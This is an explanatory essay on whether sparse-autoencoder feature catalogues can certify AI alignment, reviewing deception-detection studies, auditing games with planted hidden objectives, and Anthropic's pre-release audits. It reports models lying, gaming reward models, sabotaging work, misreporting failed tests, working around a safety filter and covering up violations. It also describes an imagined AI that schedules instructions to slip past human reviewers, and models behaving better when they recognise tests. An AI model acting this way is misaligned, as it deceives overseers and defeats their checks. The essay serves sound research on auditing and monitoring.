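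In the credential hunt, suppressing the features for risk made the model less aggressive, though some readers have taken this research to show the opposite. The misunderstanding may come from a more general finding, that features of this kind encourage bad actions in some contexts and discourage them in others by making the risk more salient. Suppressing a feature where it discourages a bad action could plausibly make a model less careful.

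Anthropic suggests that the entry represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. A simple invented model shows how this could produce three behaviours. If the entry has strength s, the ordinary way of doing the task always scores 1, the risky way scores s, and refusal scores 3 × (s − 2) once s exceeds 2. The model does whatever scores highest.

| Strength of the entry | Ordinary method | Risky method | Refusal | Behaviour |
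|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Does the task normally |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Takes the risk |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Refuses |

The label "unsafe and risky code" is correct in all three rows, but an inspector who knew only the label could not predict whether the entry would make the model more or less dangerous.

Other labels can be misleading too. In the same investigation, steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. The researchers suspect that negative emotions lead the model to stop and think. Someone sorting features into safe and dangerous by their labels would probably have put these in the wrong groups.

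In another episode, features for secrecy and policy violations fired while the model worked around a safety filter that had blocked it. A separate tool, which turns activations into text, indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. For a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. Such awareness makes an action more worrying, but a model can knowingly break a rule without trying to deceive anyone.

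### Deception without a deception feature

Critics of enumerative safety argue that danger lies in a model's high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness, rather than in single features. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that helps people attack others or to one that recognises weapons in luggage. The critics compare features to atoms, because you can learn little from a substance's atoms about whether it is poisonous. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, might consist of features for the date, the place and what users need. None of these is suspicious, and a model without them would be less useful.

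Some of the danger may also lie outside the network. A model could follow harmful instructions it found in a document, using only its ability to read and carry out instructions. The catalogue would include that ability but not the contents of every document the model might read.

One prominent critic dismissed enumerative safety outright in 2023, but was later surprised by the success of sparse autoencoders and now accepts that enumerative safety could turn out to be the final goal of interpretability. This change of mind mostly concerns whether researchers can build the catalogue. The critic still doubts that a catalogue can rule out behaviour that emerges from many features acting together, and points out that a model may use a flattery feature only to recognise flattery in others.

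The following invented example has no feature for deception, but one of the two models in it lies. A coding model has run some tests, which failed, and must choose what to tell the user. It gives each possible report a score:

score = accuracy + w × expected approval

Here w is the weight the model puts on approval. One model has w = 1 and the other has w = 2.

| Report | Accuracy | Expected approval | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
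|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tests failed" | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| "The tests passed" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The model with w = 1 tells the truth and the one with w = 2 lies. Both represent the test results, the accuracy of each report and the user's likely reaction, so their catalogues are identical. A list of which features are connected would also be the same. The models differ only in w, the strength of one connection, and a model of this kind lies in this situation when w exceeds about 1.43.

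The deep deceptiveness argument applies the same idea to more capable systems. In its example, an AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people, and its developers have trained it to abandon any line of thought that looks deceptive. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays, which happen because people stop to review them, but its training prevents it from thinking about how to avoid review. It therefore treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle and translates the problem into an abstract network of nodes and connections, as it might for a delivery route. Searching this network for a solution, it finds that it should send the long instructions on a particular weekday, after about a dozen short ones.

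The plan gets the instructions past the reviewers, but each step uses a general skill that the AI also needs for honest work. Training the AI not to use those skills would make it much less capable. On this argument, deception arises because deceiving people really would help the AI achieve its goal, and a capable system is good at finding strategies that help.

A complete catalogue would still be of some use in this story. To find its solution, the AI has to represent how carefully each person checks its instructions, so that information would appear somewhere in the catalogue. But in the abstract network it might be only a number on a connection, and an inspector would have to trace where the number came from to see what it meant. Because the story is fictional, it shows only how deception could arise without deceptive parts, not how often it does.

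The researcher Evan Hubinger raised a different problem in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, which is that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. If it has never had an opportunity to seize power, it needs no plan for doing so. It might cooperate because doing what an overseer wants is usually a good way to gain influence. If the overseer disappeared, the same reasoning could lead it to behave very differently.

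Unlike a model that keeps checking for a chance to deceive, the model Hubinger describes isn't waiting for one, so its deception features could stay inactive for as long as it cooperated. A complete catalogue would list the concepts it might use later, such as overseers and influence, but a harmless model would have these too. Hubinger's model would differ from the harmless one in how it combines these concepts, and perhaps only in situations that nobody has created.

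### Do deception entries fire when models lie?

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deception-related fire when models lie. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. Each model read a transcript of the earlier rounds and learned that it was the secret leader of the Fascists. Other players then asked directly which team it was on, and it would probably lose if it told the truth.

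All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the results are weak evidence of how often each model lies. Grok 3, for example, lied in 2 of 10 trials.

The researchers examined some of the lies with public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. Entries labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most examples. Only an entry for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

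They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering with more than 100 entries related to deception. In this version of the game, the model led the Slugs against the Snails. It still claimed to be a Snail even when the researchers turned deception entries down as far as the software allowed, although turning down an entry for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. This suggests that the deception entries may represent deception as a topic, so a model might still lie when they are suppressed, even if it stops discussing lies.

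The deception entries may have stayed inactive for other reasons. Their labels came from language models and may be wrong, or the dictionaries may lack the relevant entry, in which case a complete catalogue would do better. The model may also have treated the lie as an ordinary move in a game, since the prompt told it to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. An entry for real betrayal might then correctly stay inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. But they do show that inactive deception entries are weak evidence that a model is telling the truth.

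In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. This time they ignored the labels and compared the activity of all the entries. The patterns differed visibly between responses that carried out a trade and responses that refused. But the entries that best separated the two groups included ones for trading transactions, code that executes trades and quantity fields in structured data. The difference may only reflect whether a response contained a trade, and carrying out an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it.

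*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) offers better evidence that dictionaries contain information about lies. It compares two kinds of classifier for detecting lies told by Gemma 2 27B. One uses the model's raw activations, and the other uses dictionary entries from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. On most of the datasets, the classifiers that used dictionary entries did about as well as the others or slightly worse. Entries can therefore preserve information that distinguishes lies from honest answers, even if no single entry labelled as deception does so reliably.

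### What counts as deception?

To check whether a deception feature works, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model was deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field doesn't yet have suitable examples. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To identify it, researchers must know something about the model's beliefs and goals, not only whether its statements are true.

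This is difficult because an animal or a model can mislead others without trying to influence what they believe. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. Smith and colleagues group the opossum and the dog with a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model probably responds to the name and has no particular aim concerning Alice's beliefs.

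Role-play causes another difficulty, because a model may read a request to deceive someone in a fictional scenario as an instruction to act a part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be lying or may now believe something different.

Researchers define deception in several ways. DeLeeuw and colleagues count output that misrepresents reality or misleads, without assuming anything about what the model believes. Others study lying, in which a model outputs something it believes to be false. The table compares these two definitions with Smith and colleagues' definition of strategic deception.

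| Behaviour | Misleading output | Saying what it believes is false | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident but honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Copying a common bug into code that the model could have written correctly | Yes | Arguably | No |
| A false claim about its team in a game | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| True facts chosen to give a false impression | Yes | No | Yes |

The bug example comes from *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, in which Hubinger separates ordinary dishonesty from the narrower danger of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model looks aligned during training because it is actively trying to look aligned, as a means to some other end. A perfect detector of false statements would miss the case in the last row of the table, and it could also miss a deceptively aligned model that produces no false statements during training.

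An auditor therefore has to choose a definition of deception before reading the catalogue. Even a perfectly accurate label, such as "says something it believes is false", would be useful under one definition but insufficient under another.

### Circuits, activity and suspicion

Defenders of enumerative safety can answer much of this by making claims about circuits instead of single features, as the original proposal did. In the example of the failed tests, a circuit could show how strongly expected approval affects what the model reports.

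To do this, auditors need a map that includes the strength of each connection, and a description of the forbidden circuit that doesn't rely on a deception label. That description is hard to write because honest explanation and deception may use almost the same circuit, and differ mainly in whether the speaker aims to leave the listener with a true belief or a false one. For example, a rule that the model's predictions about what a listener will believe must not affect what it says would also forbid good teaching, because good teachers choose their words by predicting what students will believe.

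Auditors could instead make claims about when a feature is active. Templeton and colleagues asked, for example, which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on making weapons of mass destruction. Such claims distinguish models that use a feature from models that merely have it. But features often respond both to a concept in the abstract and to instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities fires on both unsafe code and discussions of it. This makes it more likely to respond to an unfamiliar vulnerability, but its activity alone doesn't show whether the model is writing unsafe code or explaining why the code is unsafe.

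How active a feature is can also be a poor guide to how much it influences the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues studied how Claude works out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five that mattered most to the answer but ranked only 70th in activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most, so a monitor that watched only the ten most active would have missed seven of the ten most influential.

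To show that a deception feature never fires when a model reports on its own work, auditors would have to check every possible report, but they can test only a sample. Enumerative safety was meant to avoid this problem, although the auditors would be observing more than the model's output.

A more modest use of the list is to flag suspicious behaviour for further investigation. Anthropic did this while training Mythos Preview. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. An automated system then grouped the transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups that remained.

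The filtering is necessary because each entry's threshold is set to flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If researchers monitored 20 entries that varied independently, at least one entry would flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). An entry can be useful for this purpose even if it has many innocent causes, as long as it fires more often on worrying transcripts than on others. But a transcript that no entry flags may still contain deception, and reviewers need a definition of deception to judge the transcripts they read.

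Smith and colleagues suggest investigating further by changing what the model believes about the situation and checking whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a model has told a user that the tests passed when they failed. Reviewers could rerun the conversation with a user who mentions having access to the test log, without revealing the result. If the model still says that the tests passed, it may be making a mistake or repeating a habit. If it now admits the failure, its earlier false report may have depended on what it thought the user could find out. That dependence would be much stronger evidence of strategic deception than the activity of any one catalogue entry.

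## What have feature dictionaries contributed to actual alignment audits?

Since 2025, auditors have used feature dictionaries on models with planted faults and on commercial models shortly before release. A dictionary might reveal an unknown problem, help explain one that auditors had already noticed, or support the conclusion that a model has no such problem. The third use would be the most important because enumerative safety depends on concluding that problems are absent.

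### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and others at Anthropic ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the secret objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the training and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

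In the first of three training stages, the researchers trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places and answers that end by recommending films. In the second, they trained it to exploit all but five of these biases in its answers. They left those five out to test whether the model had learned the general objective or only a collection of habits. In the replication, the model exploited those five more often too.

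Finally, the researchers trained the model to hide what it was doing. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect an AI's behaviour, so hiding its objective was also a way for the model to pursue it.

Four teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The game therefore shows that the extra access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model.

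The dictionary helped expose the objective, but its training data included the synthetic documents, an advantage that auditors of an ordinary model would not have.

Auditors could also find clues to the biases without a dictionary. Semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, could lead them to the descriptions of the biases. They could also ask the model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 20 attempts have about a 91% chance of producing at least one clue. Asking the model to write the user's next message worked in only 1.2% of attempts.

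Both prompting tricks failed on the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They added up each entry's activity on the token that introduces the assistant's reply across many prompts, and examined the 20 entries with the highest totals. One fired when the model exploited various biases, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or encouraging the user to vote. It also fired on the documents that had taught the model about these biases.

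In the original Llama model, the same entry responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor relying on a label based on ordinary text would have had little reason to suspect the entry. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the hidden objective when they found it, and they say they are unsure whether the entry would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. This result is better evidence that a dictionary can represent a planted objective than that auditors could find the objective by reading labels.

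### Replaying the game with AI auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can start fresh each time. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

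Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. In one run, the agent used the feature dictionary to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model's behaviour. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such tools more broadly. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming problems. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the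 planted behaviour.

The dictionary tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and recorded the 50 most active entries on every token. If each prompt had 20 tokens, this would produce 50,000 readings. To reduce that number, another language model kept only the tokens on which the active entries shared a theme.

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. Adding the dictionary made little difference for any of the four kinds of training. The best tool, which used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58%.

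The dictionary did help considerably with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. Entries for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Other tools helped even more:

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 |
| Chat and the dictionary | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracles, which describe activations in words | 14 |
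| Chat and an auxiliary model that writes openings for replies | 15 |
| Chat and an auxiliary model that writes plain text to continue | 15 |

A gain of seven runs on one model raises the average over all 56 models by about 0.8 percentage points, so a tool can be very useful on one model but barely affect the overall score.

Sometimes the dictionary provided a clue that the agent failed to use. In a model that faked programming solutions, the dictionary showed entries for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for fake solutions. A more capable agent might have made the connection.

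The 50 prompts also limited what the dictionary could reveal. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. Searching the complete catalogue might depend less on the choice of prompts, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this.

They also warn that such narrow training leaves traces that may be easier to detect than misalignment that develops naturally. But the agent used a dictionary trained on the original Llama, so the dictionary may have had no entries for anything the narrow training added.

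Auditors can catch some planted faults without looking inside the model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, which a human auditor used to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence against the other two. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do hide it.

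### Comparisons with simpler classifiers

Auditors who already know what they are looking for can train a probe on labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared this approach with SAEs. They used activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to try to detect prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful.

The training prompts included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking the model to count the words in a harmful text. The researchers then tested the classifiers on prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a classifier using a few meaningful dictionary entries to perform better on these new prompts, since it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

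The results showed the opposite. On the new prompts, an ordinary probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier using a single dictionary entry could not properly separate even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 entries could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the single-entry classifier and the probe.

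Marks, who led the auditing game paper, objected that this doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier generalise, because harmful intent might not reduce to a few entries. The objection is fair for the tests that used only a few entries.

Another of the team's experiments avoids the objection because its probes were trained on the dictionary's full reconstruction of each activation, so they could use everything the dictionary had captured. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, they scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new ones. A complete dictionary would have reproduced the activations exactly, and the scores would not have differed. The part the dictionary missed therefore contained information relevant to harmful intent, and the loss was barely visible in tests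 on familiar prompts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison across 113 classification tasks, including recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines and happy tweets. For each task, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data and then measured its score on separate test data. They did this once choosing only from standard methods and once with dictionary-based classifiers added.

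With plenty of data, the selection procedure chose a dictionary-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on the test data fell slightly. Dictionaries also did not consistently help when examples were scarce, one class was much more common, or some labels were wrong. In a separate comparison on eight tasks, dictionary-based classifiers often performed worse than an ordinary probe after changes such as a switch to another language.

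Both groups did find dictionaries useful for spotting faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that an entry for question marks was one of the best at separating their harmless prompts from their harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected the data before training the probes, so the probes also benefited from the dictionary. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the ordinary texts that a probe responded to most strongly.

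Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes beat dictionary-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour. These and other disappointing results led the Google DeepMind team to give SAE research lower priority. The team still recommended dictionaries for investigating puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

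### Discovery instead of detection

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends dictionaries by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. In the disappointing tests, researchers start with a concept, such as harmful intent, and try to detect it or steer with it. Labelled examples and ordinary prompting already work well for this. Dictionaries have the advantage when researchers don't yet know which concept matters.

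Suppose researchers want to know what makes people click on a news headline. They know what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts clicks. With a dictionary, they can compare thousands of candidate concepts with the data. An auditor could similarly look for concepts that become more active when a model starts to misbehave. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which Miles Wang and others used dictionaries to find features linked to a model's problematic behaviour.

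This argument supports the original hope of catching "unknown unknowns", but not the conclusion that something is absent. Dictionaries also need to be compared with simpler methods of discovery. In the auditing game, semantic search could find the relevant documents too. In AuditBench, the agent had to discover a behaviour without knowing what it was looking for, and the dictionary still helped little on average. This weakens the case that dictionaries are especially good at finding unknown problems, although better-chosen prompts or a better agent might have given a different result.

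Marks agreed that people who saw SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed. He had used SAEs to group activations approximately and had long doubted that complete, precise interpretability would be much more valuable. He attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems.

He saw more value in distinguishing mechanisms that researchers cannot separate with labelled data. For example, one model might give the answer it believes, while another gives the answer it thinks its user believes. If researchers can only label examples on which the user is right, the two models look identical. Knowing the models' internal concepts might help researchers tell them apart. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would often arise if researchers put as much effort into creating better data as into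 interpretability.

### Anthropic's audits of its own models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first investigation of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken partway through the model's later training. They used it to compare an early version with the final model, ranking features by how much their average activation had increased.

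On tests that tempt a model to misbehave, several of the largest increases from the early version to the final one were in entries for fake, fictional or machine-generated content. Another was in an entry for AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an online community interested in AI safety. These changes suggested that the final model recognised the scenarios as artificial more strongly. Anthropic had already noticed that the model increasingly mentioned being tested, so the dictionary mainly added internal evidence for a change visible in the model's answers.

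The researchers then suppressed directions that might represent this awareness. Ten came from the dictionary, and four from the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" and its fictional counterpart. The table shows the results for three tests.

| Test | Normally mentions being tested | Normally misbehaves | Highest rate of misbehaviour after suppression |
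|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented scenarios, suppressing ten random dictionary entries caused no misbehaviour, so the increase in misbehaviour was probably not just a result of disrupting the model. In separate multi-turn tests, suppressing the entry for fake or suspicious content led the model to train a classifier on private data marked "do not use". Suppressing the direction that distinguishes fictional from real scenarios also increased several kinds of bad behaviour, but the researchers had found that direction without a dictionary.

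Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even after suppression, the model misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios. The dictionary therefore helped show that the behavioural tests might make the model look safer than it was.

In the same audit, Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed over training, and no evidence that the model was strategically trying to fool its evaluators. The researchers added that the experiments were "far from airtight" and could not conclusively rule out deception.

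That caution was justified, because the comparison was designed to find changes and would have missed a deception feature that was equally active in both versions. The published table lists the ten largest increases on each of six datasets, which is at most 60 different entries from a catalogue whose entry numbers run past one million. Anthropic did not present this as an inspection of the whole catalogue.

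Anthropic tried SAE features, activation oracles, and maps of the connections between features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. The researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. The model mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. This wasn't clearly an improvement, because other analysis in the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The blogger agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

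For Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers trained a dictionary on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the system card, they used gradient attribution to choose features that mattered to the model's output. Gradient attribution multiplies a feature's activity by an estimate of how much the output would change if the activity rose by one unit. A feature with an activity of 10 and an effect of 0.01 per unit scores 0.1, while a less active feature, with an activity of 4 and an effect of 0.5 per unit, scores 2.

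The chosen entries had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". They were active when early versions of the model broke rules and covered up the violations. The dictionary helped to explain behaviour that was already visible in the transcripts. The steering experiments also tested whether particular features influenced that behaviour. In one, suppressing the entry for risky code mostly stopped a search for credentials.

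Anthropic also used dictionary entries to monitor transcripts from the model's training, and continued to monitor internal signals for Claude Opus 4.7. The monitored concepts included reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The researchers chose these concepts in advance, so this use is closer to detection than discovery, and ordinary probes might work equally well. For Mythos 5, Anthropic again reported significant awareness of being evaluated or graded, which the model did not always mention.

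These audits used dictionaries to question the results of behavioural tests and to investigate misconduct. According to Anthropic's June 2026 research update, researchers usually start by finding transcripts with worrying behaviour, then identify the important features active in them, and then use those features for monitoring or further analysis.

### Dictionaries for whole messages

Reading dictionary entries is laborious even when auditors already have a suspicious transcript. If 50 entries are active on each of 300 tokens, the auditor has 15,000 readings to consider, and many concern spelling or grammar. To reduce this work, the June 2026 update introduces the turn-averaged SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the average of the activations over a whole message from the user or the assistant. With 50 active entries per message, the auditor would have only 50 readings to consider.

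Anthropic tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 7B with an example in which a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The most active entries in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active entry in the turn-averaged dictionary concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which would be much more useful to an auditor.

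Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of dictionary and chose the turn-averaged entries as the better complete description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to use the active entries to identify which of ten messages they came from, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged entries and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often identify particular words.

Averaging could also hide a brief but important signal. If a feature has a strength of 10 on one token in a 1,000-token message and is absent from the rest, its average strength is 0.01. A feature for the message's general tone might have a strength of 1 throughout, which would make its average 100 times as high. An auditor looking for a secret trigger or a momentary decision to deceive would therefore need to examine individual tokens.

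## Can an alignment verdict rest on less than a complete catalogue?

Anthropic's audits used feature dictionaries without examining every feature in them. Such audits can support limited verdicts, for example that a model knowingly broke a rule in one transcript, or that it rarely misbehaves in situations like those tested. Researchers disagree about whether any method could support a verdict about untested situations, and about what to aim for if none can.

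### Combining several weak checks

In 2025, Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor output testing was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability could be that reliable, because a deceptive AI can write whatever its overseers want to read but should find it harder to fake its internal activity. He came to think that this argument held interpretability to a lower standard than output testing, since superposition and reconstruction error did not look easier to overcome than a model's ability to recognise tests. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that year, reported that Nanda considered interpretability's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

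Nanda proposes combining many imperfect checks instead. Besides interpretability, developers could have a second AI read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or put the same question to many copies of the model and look for inconsistencies. If each check missed 30% of dangerous models independently of the others, it would take six checks to bring the share missed by all of them below 0.1% (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). In practice, six would probably not be enough, because a model that recognises tests may pass several of them for the same reason. Interpretability is useful here mainly if it fails in different situations from the other checks.

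Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now works this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are problems researchers can test today that stand in for a longer-term goal. In a December 2025 talk, Nanda gave the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be confused or sabotaging the code, and he thought a proper response would require a rigorous account of what happened. Investigators can look for that account without a complete catalogue because the question concerns a single action. If they find that the model was confused, they have ruled out sabotage only in that incident.

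A 2026 reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns that this approach gives up on understanding. It distinguishes learning how a model works from improving a chosen score. Methods that look inside a model take extra effort, but researchers judge them by the same score as methods that don't. Researchers will therefore keep the methods that score best, even if those methods teach them nothing about the model. This matters for an alignment verdict because the scores come from situations that researchers have tested. To expect the same behaviour elsewhere, they need some idea of why the model behaves well. The reply doesn't show that researchers can gain such an understanding, which Nanda doubts.

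### The case for full understanding

Amodei was more hopeful in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He presented interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but did not explicitly call it the only one. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4, defended the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares most current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a misleading picture. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

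Gao's team tries to make the model itself easier to understand by training weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. It had more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the explanation did not cover the MLPs. In weight-sparse models, Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

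To test a circuit, the team replaces the activity of everything outside it with average values and checks whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour on the prompts tested, but the test can't show that the rest of the network is harmless, because it switches the rest off. Gao says neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, and every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. Weight-sparse training also cannot scale to frontier models. Gao hopes it could produce a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, and that studying this model would show researchers how to do the same for GPT-2.

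Gao also considers parameter decomposition promising. This method splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. This is an advantage for audits because a dictionary can miss a dangerous rule that the data never trigger, while components that add up to all the weights must include it. However, the method separates components according to which inputs need them, so it can't separate a rule that the data never trigger from other unused weights. Auditors might be able to measure how much of the network remained unexplained without knowing what the unexplained part did.

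One reader of Gao's post objected that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The reader had hoped that looser arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because some parts of a network can compensate when others are removed. Suppose attention head A contributes 3 units to a deceptive answer and head B contributes none, but B contributes 2.5 when researchers remove A. Removing A changes the total by only 0.5, and removing B alone changes nothing, so an auditor who tests one head at a time could dismiss both.

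### Looking only at high-level behaviour

Dmitry Vaintrob thinks that completely understanding AIs down to their neurons is neither likely nor desirable. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a response to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he compares networks to bridges. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because small-scale details affect the structure only through a few large-scale quantities, such as strain. If networks have a similar separation of scales, deception would be a high-level behaviour, and only a couple of such behaviours would be active on any token. At two per token, an inspector would check 2,000 behaviours in a 1,000-token answer, even if the model had billions of low-level features.

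This would be an efficient way to monitor a running model, but auditors could not use it to predict what the model will do. A secret trigger is a small detail that switches on a high-level behaviour. Monitoring might catch the behaviour once it started, but an inspection before release could miss the trigger.

Vaintrob accepts that a network could in principle hide deception as securely as encryption hides a message. He doubts that ordinary training produces such networks, because the algorithms that a network can learn are a special class. Similarly, engineers can prove things about programs that people actually write, even though nobody can prove much about arbitrary programs. He offers these ideas as plausible stories to show that interpretability isn't hopeless, and considers none of them more than 50% likely.

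### Natural language autoencoders

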